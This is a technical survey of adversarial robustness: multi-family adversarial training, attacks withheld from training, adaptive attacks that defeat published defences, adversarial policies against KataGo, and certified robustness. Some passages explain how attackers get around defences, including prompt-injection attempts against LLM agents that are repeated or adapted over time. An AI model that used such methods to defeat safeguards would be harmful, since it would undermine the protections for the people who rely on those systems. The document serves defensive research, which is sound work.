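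The choice also depends on who runs the model. A company that keeps its model on its own servers can run the classifiers on every request. If it publishes the weights, anyone who downloads them can run the model without the classifiers, so only protection trained into the weights comes with the model.

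## Robustness to attacks outside the training family

Training a model against one attack family doesn't guarantee robustness to others. Training on one realistic Android attack barely helped against a second, as described earlier, although SecPO did protect against injection methods left out of its training. In *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, Tramèr and Boneh (2019) trained a CIFAR-10 network against small changes to every pixel value. It classified 71.0% of images correctly under that attack, but only 16.4% when the attacker could instead make large changes to a few pixels.

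### Two rules for training on several families

The obvious remedy is to train on all the expected families at once. Tramèr and Boneh run a separate attack for each family on every training input, then combine the results in one of two ways. With $n$ families and sets of permitted changes $S_1,\dots,S_n$, the average rule minimizes the mean of the losses:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_{\delta\in S_i}L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\right]$$

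The maximum rule trains only on the attack that does the most damage to that input:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{i}\;\max_{\delta\in S_i}L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\right]$$

Both rules need every attack for every input, so the time spent on attacks grows in proportion to the number of families.

The table shows the results for a large CIFAR-10 network. The $\ell_\infty$ attacker can change each pixel value by up to 4 steps out of 255. The $\ell_1$ attacker can change pixel values by any amount, as long as the sizes of the changes add up to no more than 2,000 steps over the whole image. In the last column, the attacker uses whichever family works on each image.

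| Training | Clean accuracy | Under $\ell_\infty$ | Under $\ell_1$ | Under either |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| $\ell_\infty$ only | 92.0% | 71.0% | 16.4% | 16.4% |
| $\ell_1$ only | 90.8% | 53.4% | 66.2% | 53.1% |
| Both, average rule | 91.1% | 64.1% | 60.8% | 59.4% |
| Both, maximum rule | 91.2% | 65.7% | 62.5% | 61.1% |

Adding the second attack family to $\ell_\infty$ training lowered clean accuracy by less than one point. The loss in robustness was larger. Under the maximum rule, the network was 5.3 points less accurate against $\ell_\infty$ attacks than a network trained only on those attacks, and 3.7 points less accurate against $\ell_1$ attacks than one trained only on $\ell_1$ attacks. The difference between the two rules is small enough to be chance, since the tests used 1,000 images.

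Results were much worse on handwritten digits, although the task is easier. Networks trained separately against $\ell_\infty$, $\ell_1$ and $\ell_2$ attacks kept 91.1%, 78.5% and 71.8% accuracy, respectively, against the attack family each was trained on. A network trained on all three with the maximum rule kept 52.4% when the attacker could choose the family. Its clean accuracy was 97.2%, compared with 99.4% for ordinary training.

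Gradient masking explains part of this failure. The $\ell_\infty$ network learned filters that ignore pixel values below about 0.3, the size of its training budget. Most pixels in these images are black, with a value of zero, so an $\ell_\infty$ attack cannot push them past the threshold. An $\ell_1$ attack can, but the gradient at zero does not show which pixels to change. A gradient-based $\ell_1$ attack therefore left the network with 66.9% accuracy, while a gradient-free one cut it to 15.0%. The networks trained on all three families learned the same filters, which made them look more robust to the $\ell_1$ and $\ell_2$ attacks in training than they were.

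### Why two kinds of robustness can conflict

Tramèr and Boneh prove that against some pairs of attacks, no classifier can have better average accuracy than guessing. They use the artificial task of Tsipras and colleagues described in the section on why accuracy falls. In the example there, the task has one strong feature, which equals the label 95% of the time, and 10,000 weak ones. An $\ell_\infty$ attacker with a budget of 0.06 can make all the weak features look like those of the other class. An $\ell_1$ attacker with a budget of 2 can use it all to flip the strong feature from −1 to 1.

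Suppose the $\ell_\infty$ attacker alters inputs of class +1. The strong feature still looks like class +1, and the weak ones now look like class −1. If the $\ell_1$ attacker instead alters inputs of class −1, the strong feature looks like class +1 and the weak ones still look like class −1. The two groups of altered inputs have exactly the same distribution, but their correct labels are opposite. If a classifier answers +1 on 70% of them, it is right on 70% of the first group and 30% of the second. The same holds with the classes exchanged, so

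$$\text{accuracy under } \ell_\infty + \text{accuracy under } \ell_1 \le 100\%$$

A classifier that uses only the strong feature is 95% accurate under the $\ell_\infty$ attack but at most 5% accurate under the $\ell_1$ attack. A classifier that averages the weak features is 99.9% accurate under $\ell_1$ and 0.1% accurate under $\ell_\infty$. A second theorem replaces the $\ell_1$ attack with small rotations and shifts, which can hide the strong feature among the weak ones, and gives nearly the same result.

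The conflict depends on the budgets. With an $\ell_1$ budget below 1, the attacker cannot change the strong feature's sign, and the classifier that uses it keeps 95% accuracy under both attacks. Tramèr and Boneh caution that real data is far more complex than this task. The theorem shows that a conflict is possible, and the CIFAR-10 results are consistent with a milder one. But both jointly trained CIFAR-10 networks reached 100% accuracy on their training data, so the cause may be poor generalization rather than an unavoidable conflict.

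### Average and worst-family accuracy

A single score for several families can hide a serious weakness. These three invented classifiers have the following robust accuracies:

| Classifier | Pixel changes | Rotations | Stickers | Average | Worst family |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 75% | 10% | 55% | 10% |
| B | 60% | 50% | 40% | 50% | 40% |
| C | 46% | 45% | 44% | 45% | 44% |

Average accuracy ranks A first and C last, and worst-family accuracy reverses the order. If 90% of attacks are pixel changes and the rest are stickers, A classifies 73% of attacked images correctly and C classifies 45.8%. But attackers who discover A's weakness can all switch to stickers, which lowers its accuracy to 10%. The average is useful only if the defender knows the mix of attacks and expects it to last.

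An attacker who can try every family on each image may cause more errors than one limited to the worst family. Each family fools C on more than half of the images, so together they could fool it on every image if their failures overlap little. On CIFAR-10, Tramèr and Boneh found that the failures mostly coincided. The maximum-rule network had 62.5% accuracy under its worse family and 61.1% when the attacker could choose the family for each image.

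Maini, Wong and Kolter (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, report results in which average and worst-case accuracy rank two digit classifiers differently. B-ABS had accuracies of 77%, 39% and 82% under three attack families, an average of 66.0%. Their own classifier had 62.7%, 67.9% and 65.0%, which gives a slightly lower average of 65.2% but a much higher worst case. Clean accuracy was 99% for B-ABS and 98.3% for theirs. The B-ABS figures come from an earlier paper that used somewhat different attack budgets, so the averages are only roughly comparable. The 39% was measured at an $\ell_2$ budget of 1.5, smaller than the 2.0 that Maini and colleagues used, so matching the budgets would probably widen the $\ell_2$ gap.

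### One attack that switches between families

The maximum rule runs a complete attack for each family and compares the results only at the end. Maini and colleagues compare the families at every step, in a method they call multi steepest descent (MSD):

1. From the current altered input, compute one attack step for each family.
2. Project each result back within that family's budget.
3. Keep the result with the highest loss and start the next step from there.

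For example, the attack can begin with many small pixel changes and then concentrate on a few pixels if that raises the loss faster. The final input always lies within at least one family's budget.

The table gives their results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. The budgets are 0.03 for $\ell_\infty$, 0.5 for $\ell_2$ and 12 for $\ell_1$, with pixel values from 0 to 1.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Under $\ell_\infty$ | Under $\ell_2$ | Under $\ell_1$ | Under any |
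|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\ell_\infty$ only | 83.3% | 50.7% | 57.3% | 16.0% | 15.6% |
| $\ell_2$ only | 90.2% | 28.3% | 61.6% | 46.6% | 27.5% |
| $\ell_1$ only | 73.3% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 7.9% | 0.0% |
| All, average rule | 84.6% | 42.5% | 65.0% | 54.0% | 40.6% |
| All, maximum rule | 81.0% | 44.9% | 61.7% | 39.4% | 34.9% |
| All, MSD | 81.1% | 48.0% | 64.3% | 53.0% | 47.0% |

Compared with the average rule, MSD lowered clean accuracy by 3.5 points and raised accuracy by 6.4 points against an attacker who can choose the attack family. The maximum rule did poorly despite targeting the same worst case, probably because its separate attacks missed harmful changes that MSD found. MSD was also less sensitive to training settings on handwritten digits, where about 40% of its runs exceeded 50% robust accuracy, while only 10% of the maximum rule's runs exceeded 40%.

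The network trained only on $\ell_1$ attacks was vulnerable to a different $\ell_1$ attack. Its accuracy was 69.1% under the PGD attack used in training but 8.4% under one that uses no gradients. As with the single-step training described earlier, the training attack had probably missed harmful changes within its budget.

Maini and colleagues also compared MSD with Tramèr and Boneh's published results, using the same large architecture and budgets. MSD had 92.0% clean accuracy and 63.2% under either attack, compared with 91.2% and 61.1% for the maximum rule. This comparison is less reliable than the table because Maini and colleagues ran each attack on MSD from a single starting point, believing the earlier tests had done the same, while Tramèr and Boneh report 20 restarts for their main attacks on CIFAR-10. In other experiments, Maini and colleagues found that restarts lowered accuracy by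 5 to 10 points, more than MSD's 2.1-point lead.

### Attacks withheld from training

A defender can't list every future attack, so a fairer test of robustness uses attack families left out of training. Maini and colleagues removed the $\ell_2$ attack from MSD training on digits. Accuracy fell by 2% under an $\ell_2$ PGD attack and by 1% under the $\ell_1$ and $\ell_\infty$ attacks. But this was an easy test of transfer, because $\ell_2$ changes lie between the other two kinds. They are neither spread evenly over all the pixels nor concentrated in a few.

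Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, built a harder benchmark, ImageNet-UA, which withholds six attacks from training. One uses the $\ell_1$ norm, one stretches the image, one alters its compressed JPEG form, and the other three add fog, snow or a striped texture called Gabor noise. An algorithm optimizes each effect to fool the network, for example by choosing the direction and brightness of the snowflakes.

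Robustness can look good or bad depending on the size of the attack, so Kang and colleagues test each attack at six sizes. They then compare the network $M$ with networks trained against that very attack:

$$\text{score} = 100\times\frac{\sum_{k=1}^{6}\text{accuracy of } M \text{ at size } \epsilon_k}{\sum_{k=1}^{6}\text{best accuracy of a specialist at size } \epsilon_k}$$

If a network's six accuracies add up to 180% and the specialists' add up to 360%, its score is 50, which means half the specialists' accuracy, not 50% accuracy. The last column of the table averages the scores for the six withheld attacks. The networks classify photographs from 100 ImageNet classes, and the budgets are on a pixel scale of 0 to 255.

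| Training attack and budget | Clean accuracy | $\ell_\infty$ score | Withheld attacks, mean score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.7% | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| $\ell_\infty$, 4 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| $\ell_\infty$, 8 | 79.8% | 82.6 | 42.2 |
| $\ell_\infty$, 32 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 31.8 |
| $\ell_2$, 600 | 84.7% | 61.9 | 40.0 |
| $\ell_2$, 1,200 | 82.3% | 72.9 | 46.8 |
| $\ell_2$, 2,400 | 76.8% | 79.6 | 50.7 |
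| $\ell_\infty$, 8, and $\ell_2$, 2,400 | 76.5% | 80.0 | 50.8 |

Adversarial training with a modest $\ell_\infty$ budget of 4 tripled the mean score against attacks not used in training and lowered clean accuracy by 2.8 points. Increasing the budget to 32 lowered clean accuracy by another 13 points and made the network less robust to the withheld attacks. Its $\ell_\infty$ score still rose, so testing only against the training family would have shown an improvement.

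Kang and colleagues recommend $\ell_2$ training as the baseline. At small budgets, its advantage over $\ell_\infty$ training mostly disappears at equal clean accuracy, since the $\ell_\infty$ network with 83.9% clean accuracy lies almost exactly on the line between the first two $\ell_2$ networks. At larger budgets, $\ell_2$ training is clearly better. Training on both $\ell_2$ and $\ell_\infty$ attacks took twice the computation and raised the score from 50.7 to 50.8, so adding a second pixel-based family barely improved robustness to the withheld families.

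Training without any adversarial examples can help too. AugMix, which mixes random alterations of each training image, raised an ordinary network's mean score from 13.2 to 23.2 and its clean accuracy from 94.2% to 95.1%. (These networks were trained on all 1,000 ImageNet classes, so their clean accuracies aren't comparable with those in the table.) AugMix protects much less than adversarial training does, but a defender who doesn't know what attacks to expect can use it without losing clean accuracy.

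An attack can also fall outside the training family by combining two families that were each used in training. Tramèr and Boneh let the attacker split its budget between pixel changes and rotations and shifts. A CIFAR-10 network trained on both families kept 65.7% accuracy when the attacker had to choose one for each image, and 56.0% when the attacker could mix them. On digits, mixing lowered accuracy from 83.8% to 62.6%. Mixing $\ell_\infty$ and $\ell_1$ changes lowered accuracy less, from 61.1% to 58.0%. This fits their proof that, for a linear classifier, such a mixture is no stronger than the better of the two attacks.

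### A broader measure of similarity

Perceptual adversarial training, which Laidlaw and colleagues introduced in 2020, replaces the list of families with a single budget for how different two images look. Pixel norms measure this badly. If someone shifts a picture of narrow black and white stripes sideways by the width of one stripe, every pixel changes by the largest possible amount, but the picture looks the same. The perceptual method passes both images through a neural network and compares its internal activations, written $\phi$:

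$$D(x,x') = \|\phi(x)-\phi(x')\|_2 \le \epsilon$$

The training attack searches for the most harmful image within a set distance of the original. A single distance limit can cover small shifts, slight colour changes and faint noise, without a separate attack for each.

The method depends on how well the network's activations match human judgement. An attacker may find changes that people barely notice but that change $\phi$ a lot, and training would leave those out. Stickers pose a different problem because people do notice them, and a budget large enough to include a conspicuous sticker might also include changes that turn one object into another. Hou and Liu list the method among several whose gains across different threats they call limited, though they did not use it as a baseline in their experiments.

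### Attacks on a model's explanation

Some evidence from attacks on GradCAM favours ordinary adversarial training over training tailored to an attack. GradCAM produces a heat map of the image regions that counted most towards a classifier's answer. An attacker may want to change the heat map but keep the answer, change the answer but keep the heat map to avoid suspicion, or change both.

In *On the Effectiveness of Explanation-Aware Adversarial Training*, Hahnemann, Noppel and colleagues (2026) compared ordinary adversarial training with defences designed for explanation-aware attacks. They tested small networks on CIFAR-10 with an $\ell_\infty$ attack budget of 8. Before hardening, the networks had at least 91.6% accuracy on clean images and 0% under an attack that targeted only their predictions.

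Three ordinary methods, including plain PGD training and TRADES, raised accuracy under the attack on the answer to more than 40%. They also stopped every attempt to make the heat map show a chosen square without changing the answer. ATEX and CRC, two existing defences built to stabilize explanations, kept less than 10% accuracy under the attack on the answer and failed to stop the attack on the heat map. Clean accuracy was 76.1% for PGD training, 79.8% for TRADES, 77.2% for CRC and 87.8% for ATEX. All the existing techniques, including those that protected better, lost between 5 and 22 points of clean accuracy.

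Hahnemann and colleagues also extended PGD training with a penalty for changes to the heat map, then varied the attacker's goal during training. The last two columns give the accuracy of the network's answers under attack.

| Attacker's goal in training | Clean accuracy | Attack on the answer | Attack on answer and heat map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change the answer | 69.6% | 41.0% | 28.0% |
| Change the answer, keep the heat map | 75.0% | 39.8% | 36.7% |
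| Change the heat map, keep the answer | 75.9% | 12.9% | 0.1% |
| Change both | 76.4% | 34.0% | 27.6% |

Networks trained on the exact goal of the final attack (fourth row) scored 9.1 points lower against it (last column) than those in the second row, though their clean accuracy was 1.4 points higher. But the third row contradicts the paper's general claim that defenders need not anticipate the attack scenario. Networks trained only on attacks on the heat map gave almost no correct answers when an attacker targeted both the heat map and the answer.

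The comparison may also be unfair to the dedicated defences. Hahnemann and colleagues ran ATEX and CRC with settings from earlier work on other explanation methods, and trained the explanation-aware variants for fewer epochs than the ordinary ones because each epoch took about six times as long. More importantly, the attacks in the study had different goals but all used the same $\ell_\infty$ budget, so the results are evidence of transfer between goals within one attack family. They provide little evidence about whether the same networks would resist a sticker or a rotation.

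### What predicts transfer

As with malware, the best-supported predictor of robustness to a new attack is how far its changes overlap in kind and size with those used in training. The results of Maini and colleagues fit this well. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, so an $\ell_2$ budget of 0.5 spread evenly moves each by about 0.009, well within the $\ell_\infty$ training budget of 0.03. The $\ell_\infty$ network was nearly as accurate under $\ell_2$ attacks as the network trained on them, at 57.3% against 61.6%. An $\ell_1$ attacker with a budget of 12 can move 12 values across their whole range, far outside anything the $\ell_\infty$ network had trained on, and its accuracy fell to 16.0%. Size matters even within one family, since in the experiments of Hou and Liu described earlier, training with a budget of 1 gave little protection at a budget of 8.

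$\ell_2$ training also helped against simulated snow and stretched images, though not much against fog. Snow and stretching look nothing like $\ell_2$ noise, so overlap in pixels can't be the whole explanation. Different attacks may exploit the same fragile features, so a network that stops using them resists several families. Or some images may be easier to classify robustly, which Tramèr and Boneh suggest because their networks tended to resist either every family or none on a given image. Nobody has tested either idea well enough to predict whether protection will reach a new family, and Hahnemann and colleagues likewise leave open why ordinary training protected explanations. For now, a defender has to measure transfer on realistic attacks kept out of both training and every decision about its settings.

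## Attackers who adapt to the hardened model

Kang and colleagues chose their withheld attacks without looking at any particular defence. A real attacker can study the hardened model first and design an attack against it. Such adaptive attacks have often cut a defence's robust accuracy far below its published figure, sometimes to zero.

Robust accuracy under a fixed attack is only an upper bound on worst-case accuracy. Suppose a model gets 100 images right and PGD fools it on 40 of them, so its accuracy under PGD is 60%. If a second attack fools it on 30 images, ten of which PGD missed, worst-case accuracy is at most 50%. More attacks can lower this bound but never raise it. Adversarial training has the same weakness because its inner maximization is also an approximate search. A test that uses the same search will miss the same harmful changes.

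### Misleading gradients

The search can miss these changes because it follows a misleading gradient. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from that year's ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, a form of the gradient masking described earlier that results from the defence's design. The paper describes three causes of obfuscated gradients and a way around each.

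- **Shattered gradients** are missing or wrong, for instance because the defence rounds its inputs. The attacker runs the defence normally but replaces the troublesome step with a smooth approximation when computing the gradient.
- **Stochastic gradients** vary because the defence makes random changes to the input or the network. The attacker averages the gradient over many random draws.
- **Vanishing or exploding gradients** come from long chains of computation, such as a loop that repeatedly cleans the image. The attacker searches only among inputs that the loop would leave unchanged, and so avoids computing a gradient through it.

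The three-weight classifier from the first section shows that a shattered gradient may offer little protection. Suppose the defender rounds each feature to the nearest 0.05 before classification. A tiny change to a feature then usually has no effect on the score, so the gradient is zero and PGD has no direction to follow. But the old attack ends at (0.05, 0.35, 0.15), where every feature is already a multiple of 0.05, so rounding leaves the point unchanged and its score is still −0.175. An attacker who ignores the rounding when computing the gradient finds this point immediately.

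Athalye and colleagues used these techniques to reduce five of the seven defences to 5% accuracy or less, and the other two to 9% and 55%. Plain adversarial training resisted the attacks much better. Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network kept 47% accuracy, and its gradients showed no sign of obfuscation.

Athalye and colleagues also list five warning signs:

- Single-step attacks succeed more often than attacks with many steps.
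- Black-box attacks succeed more often than white-box ones.
- Some inputs resist even an attack with no limit on its size.
- Random search finds adversarial examples where gradient methods find none.
- A much larger budget hardly raises the success rate.

The conflict-aware network described earlier shows the last sign, since its accuracy under PGD fell by only about four points when the budget quadrupled. Finding none of the five signs is much weaker evidence against obfuscation than finding one is for it. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) warn in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that researchers had started to treat the list as a sufficient test, although it misses some cases of obfuscation.

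### Adaptive evaluation

By 2020 nearly all new defences came with an adaptive test, up from about a third in 2018 and almost none in 2017. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) attacked thirteen of these defences from leading conferences and reduced the accuracy of every one to substantially below the claimed figure. Most added no robustness over a baseline model.

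The successful attacks used well-known tools and were simpler than those in the original papers. Many of the earlier tests had reused an attack that broke an older defence without adjusting it to the new one. Others maximized the wrong quantity. Suppose a defence combines a classifier with a detector that rejects suspicious inputs, and the attacker maximizes the sum of their losses. An altered image with a classifier loss of 10 and a detector loss of 0 scores higher than one with losses of 2 and 3, even if the detector catches the first image and misses the second. Even a perfect search would then return an attack that fails. Tramèr and colleagues often avoided this problem by altering the input until the network's internal representation of it matched that of an ordinary image from another class. A detector that accepts the ordinary image will then tend to accept the altered one.

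They also found that many combinations of a new defence with adversarial training were less robust than adversarial training alone, although researchers often claim that their new defence works even better in such a combination. If the new defence stops the training attack from finding adversarial examples, the model has nothing useful to learn from.

Tramèr and colleagues conclude that nobody can automate adaptive attacks, because each defence needs its own attack. AutoAttack is consistent with this, since Croce and Hein offered it as a minimum test. For image classifiers, good practice now combines AutoAttack with a white-box attack built for the particular defence. Practice is less settled for language models. Tests of SecPO alone allowed between ten and 1,600 attempts, and commercial developers mostly use private attacks that outsiders cannot repeat. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025)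 found that adaptive attacks defeated most of the published language-model defences it examined, many of which had very low reported attack success rates.

### A superhuman Go program

Go provides an unusually detailed record of attackers and defenders responding to each other. Two players take turns placing stones on a grid, and a player captures a connected group of enemy stones by filling every empty point next to it. KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program at the time of these experiments, learns mainly by playing against itself. It chooses moves using a neural network and search, and more search makes it stronger. Search is measured in visits per move, and 64 are enough for recent versions to play better than any human.

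*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) introduced an attacking program that beats KataGo but loses to human amateurs. It gets KataGo to build a ring of stones around a small group, then surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo does not detect the danger in time. One of the researchers learned to win this way without a computer's help.

In December 2022 KataGo's developer, David Wu, began adversarial training against this "cyclic" attack. He started 0.08% of the program's practice games from hand-written positions based on the attack, and later raised the share to a few tenths of a percent. The original attacker stopped winning. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues trained new attackers against the hardened program. These attackers could query KataGo's network but not see its weights.

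The same team also hardened a 2022 version of KataGo in nine rounds. In each round they trained the program against the latest attacker, then trained the attacker against the improved program. The last column of the table gives the computation used to train each attacker, including any earlier attacker it started from, divided by the computation used to train the program it attacked.

| Program | Attacker | Visits per move | Attacker's win rate | Relative computation |
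|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo 2022, not hardened | Original cyclic | 4,096 | 97% | 10% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | "Gift" | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | New cyclic | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | New cyclic | 65,536 | 27% | 13% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Newer cyclic | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Newer cyclic | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| Nine rounds | Last of the series | 4,096 | 59% | 26% |
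| Nine rounds | Last of the series | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| Nine rounds | Separately trained cyclic | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| Nine rounds | Separately trained cyclic | 4,096 | 4% | 5% |

An attacker can recover quickly, as the May 2024 results show. In February 2024, Wu added positions from the two attackers that had beaten the December version to the program's training. By May, the cyclic attacker's win rate at 4,096 visits had fallen from 65% to 3%, and the gift attacker's win rate at 512 visits had fallen from 91% to zero. Tseng and colleagues then trained an older cyclic attacker for another 293 GPU-days, less than 1% of the 41,511 GPU-days used to train the program. It won 75% of its games at 4,096 visits.

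The gift attack exploits a different weakness, in which KataGo needlessly lets the attacker capture two stones and plans to take one back, but a rule against repeating earlier board positions forbids the recapture. In *Beyond the Board*, an online discussion of the experiments, Wu wrote that the rule almost never matters in ordinary games and that changing it does not change the network's predictions in these positions.

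The nine-round program learned to beat each attacker it had faced, usually losing only a few percent of games at moderate search levels. The nine defence rounds took 282 GPU-days, while the nine attack rounds took 5,114, about 18 times as many. An attack can therefore need little computation compared with the program's whole training but far more than the patch against it. The difficulty for the defender is that it needs so many patches. Wu explained that cyclic positions vary in the size of the ring, the shape of the group inside it, and many other details, which combine into an enormous number of cases. Such positions are rare in self-play, so the network learns little about them, and each attacker settles on one or two weaknesses without revealing the rest. A person who knows how to answer one cyclic attack, by contrast, can answer nearly all of them.

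Hardening made attacks more difficult. The separately trained attacker won 81% of games at 512 visits but 4% at 4,096, and its progress had stalled after 1,401 GPU-days. But the last attacker in the series won 59% of games at 4,096 visits, so the 4% result doesn't prove the model is safe at that setting. The original cyclic attacker had also made little progress for a few hundred GPU-days before it suddenly improved.

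Tseng and colleagues estimate that the nine-round program is 107 Elo points weaker at ordinary Go than the undefended version, and it lost 66% of their games at 4,096 visits. It remained far stronger than any human. The simplified practice games used in this training may account for part of the decline. Tseng and colleagues made games against the attacker about 10% of the training data because, in preliminary runs, the program often became much weaker when the share was 20% or more and learned to resist the attack more slowly when it was 5% or less. The effect of Wu's own adversarial training on ordinary play is unknown, because KataGo's design changed and its normal training continued over the same period.

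A perfect Go player would also be perfectly robust, so a loss of ordinary strength isn't inevitable, and a conflict between the two goals can't explain the failures. The type of network doesn't explain them either. Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program based on a vision transformer instead of the usual convolutional network, and a cyclic attacker still won 78% of games against it at 65,536 visits. They suspect the cause is self-play, which gives a program little reason to explore positions that its own style of play rarely produces.

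*Probing and Enhancing the Robustness of GNN-based QEC Decoders with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports a similar pattern in a neural network that helps correct errors in quantum computers. Adversarial training cut an attacking agent's success rate from 91.2% to 16.2% and lowered clean accuracy from about 96% to 94.5%. Attacks at the network's weakest point succeeded 96% less often, but a newly trained agent found another weak point, which accounted for most of its successes.

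### Repeated attempts

Even an attack that rarely works can be dangerous if the attacker can keep trying. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p = 0.1\%$, the chance of at least one success in $k = 800$ attempts is $1 - 0.999^{800}$, or about 55%. The chance first exceeds 50% at 693 attempts.

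Real attempts are not independent, and the true figure can be much lower or much higher. Suppose an attack works 10% of the time on 1% of tasks and never on the rest. Its average success rate is again 0.1%, but 800 attempts on each task would succeed on only 1% of tasks, because repetition doesn't help where the model has no weakness the attack can reach. Near-copies of a failed attack also tend to fail for the same reason the original did. A defender who notices hundreds of failures may block the attacker.

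An attacker who learns from failures does better than the formula predicts. If the chance of success starts at 0.1% per attempt and rises by 0.1 points after every hundred attempts, the attacker has about a 97% chance of succeeding at least once in 800 attempts. The 8.8% success rate against SecPO on AgentDojo came from an attack that revised its injections over 800 attempts, so it doesn't imply a fixed success rate per attempt.

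Attackers can also spread their attempts over many victims. If a malicious web page fools 0.1% of the agents that read it, a million readings lead to 1,000 successes on average. Correlation between the outcomes doesn't change this average, but the actual number might vary widely if the agents all run the same model.

### Robust overfitting

Robustness may also fail to carry over to new inputs, even when the attack stays the same. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found that after a certain point in adversarial training, a network keeps getting better at resisting attacks on its training images but gets worse at resisting attacks on new ones. They call this robust overfitting. The table gives accuracy on attacked test images, with $\ell_\infty$ budgets on the 0 to 255 scale.

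| Dataset and budget | Best during training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN, 8 | 61.0% | 54.4% |
| CIFAR-10, 8 | 56.8% | 48.6% |
| CIFAR-100, 8 | 28.1% | 21.4% |
| ImageNet, 4 | 37.3% | 14.5% |

On CIFAR-10, the peak came shortly after epoch 100, when the training schedule first reduced the size of the parameter updates. Unlike catastrophic overfitting, the decline after the peak is gradual and also occurs with multi-step PGD. This decline is rare in ordinary training, so developers are used to training for as long as their resources allow.

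The remedy is to stop training early. Rice and colleagues held back 1,000 CIFAR-10 training images, attacked them regularly during training, and kept the version of the network that resisted best. This gave a ResNet-18 53.1% robust accuracy, almost the same as the 53.3% they got by choosing the best version on the test images. Training to the end with weight penalties, or with either of two ways of altering the training images, did worse than early stopping. Early stopping combined with extra unlabelled images reached 59.8%, but they chose that version on the test images.

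Early stopping also affects comparisons between training methods. Plain adversarial training, stopped at its best point, reached 57.7% accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack, while Zhang and colleagues had reported 56.6% for TRADES under the same attack. TRADES had also benefited from early stopping, and its accuracy fell to 49.4% when Rice and colleagues let training run to the end. A new method can therefore look better than an older one only because its developers stopped training at a better time.

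Robust overfitting might be avoidable in principle. Shi, Liu and Cao (2024), in *Can overfitted deep neural networks in adversarial training generalize?*, prove that a large enough network can fit its attacked training data almost perfectly and still do well on new data under attack, if the data is good, the classes are well separated and the attack budget is suitable. They prove only that such networks exist, so ordinary training may not find them.

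### Certified robustness

A certificate is a proof that no permitted change can alter the model's answer on a given input. Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs for which the answer is right and has such a proof. It gives a lower bound on worst-case accuracy, while attacks give an upper bound:

$$\text{certified accuracy} \;\le\; \text{worst-case accuracy} \;\le\; \text{accuracy under any tested attack}$$

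The three-weight classifier already has a certificate, since no change below 0.2 per feature can flip its answer. For a neural network, a certificate can come from a Lipschitz bound, which is an upper limit on how fast the scores can change as the input changes. Multiplying the layers' bounds gives a valid bound for the whole network, but often a loose one. If two layers have bounds of 2 and 3, the product is 6. If the true maximum rate is 4, the certificate covers only two-thirds of the safe distance. Developers therefore build networks from layers with small bounds, which restricts what the networks can learn.

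*LipNeXt* (2026) applies this approach to networks with up to a billion parameters. On CIFAR-10 it reports higher clean accuracy than earlier certified networks, and higher certified accuracy at $\ell_2$ budgets of 36/255 and 72/255. At 108/255, or about 0.42, an older network, AOL, has the highest certified accuracy in the paper's comparison, at 49.0%, with 71.6% clean accuracy. The hardened CIFAR-10 models in RobustBench average 91.8% clean accuracy and 76.4% under AutoAttack at a slightly larger $\ell_2$ budget of 0.5. The models differ in design and training data, but proving robustness clearly still means giving up a lot of ordinary accuracy.

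Randomized smoothing loses less. It classifies many copies of the input with random noise added and returns the most common answer. If the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$ and a share $p$ of all possible noisy copies gets that answer, no $\ell_2$ change smaller than $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$ can alter the result, where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. With $\sigma = 0.5$ and $p = 93.3\%$, the certified distance is 0.75. Because $p$ has to be estimated from a sample, the guarantee holds only with high probability, and every answer requires many runs of the network. *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (2026) describes a method that also uses smoothing noise and reports 85.4% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 44.3% certified accuracy at a distance of 0.75. At a distance of 2, certified accuracy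 is at most 12.5%.

A certificate remains valid against attacks invented later, but only those within its budget. An $\ell_2$ change of 108/255, spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image, moves each pixel value by only about two steps out of 255, while the usual $\ell_\infty$ budget allows eight. Such a certificate offers no guarantee against a sticker, a rotation or an injected instruction.

More data raises certified accuracy too. According to *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), generated images have added up to 8 points, and one study of CIFAR-10 found that each doubling of the training set added about 5%. Larger networks don't remove the need for more data. When *LipNeXt* scaled up its network on the small standard datasets, clean accuracy kept rising but certified accuracy fell. The paper attributes the drop to robust overfitting.
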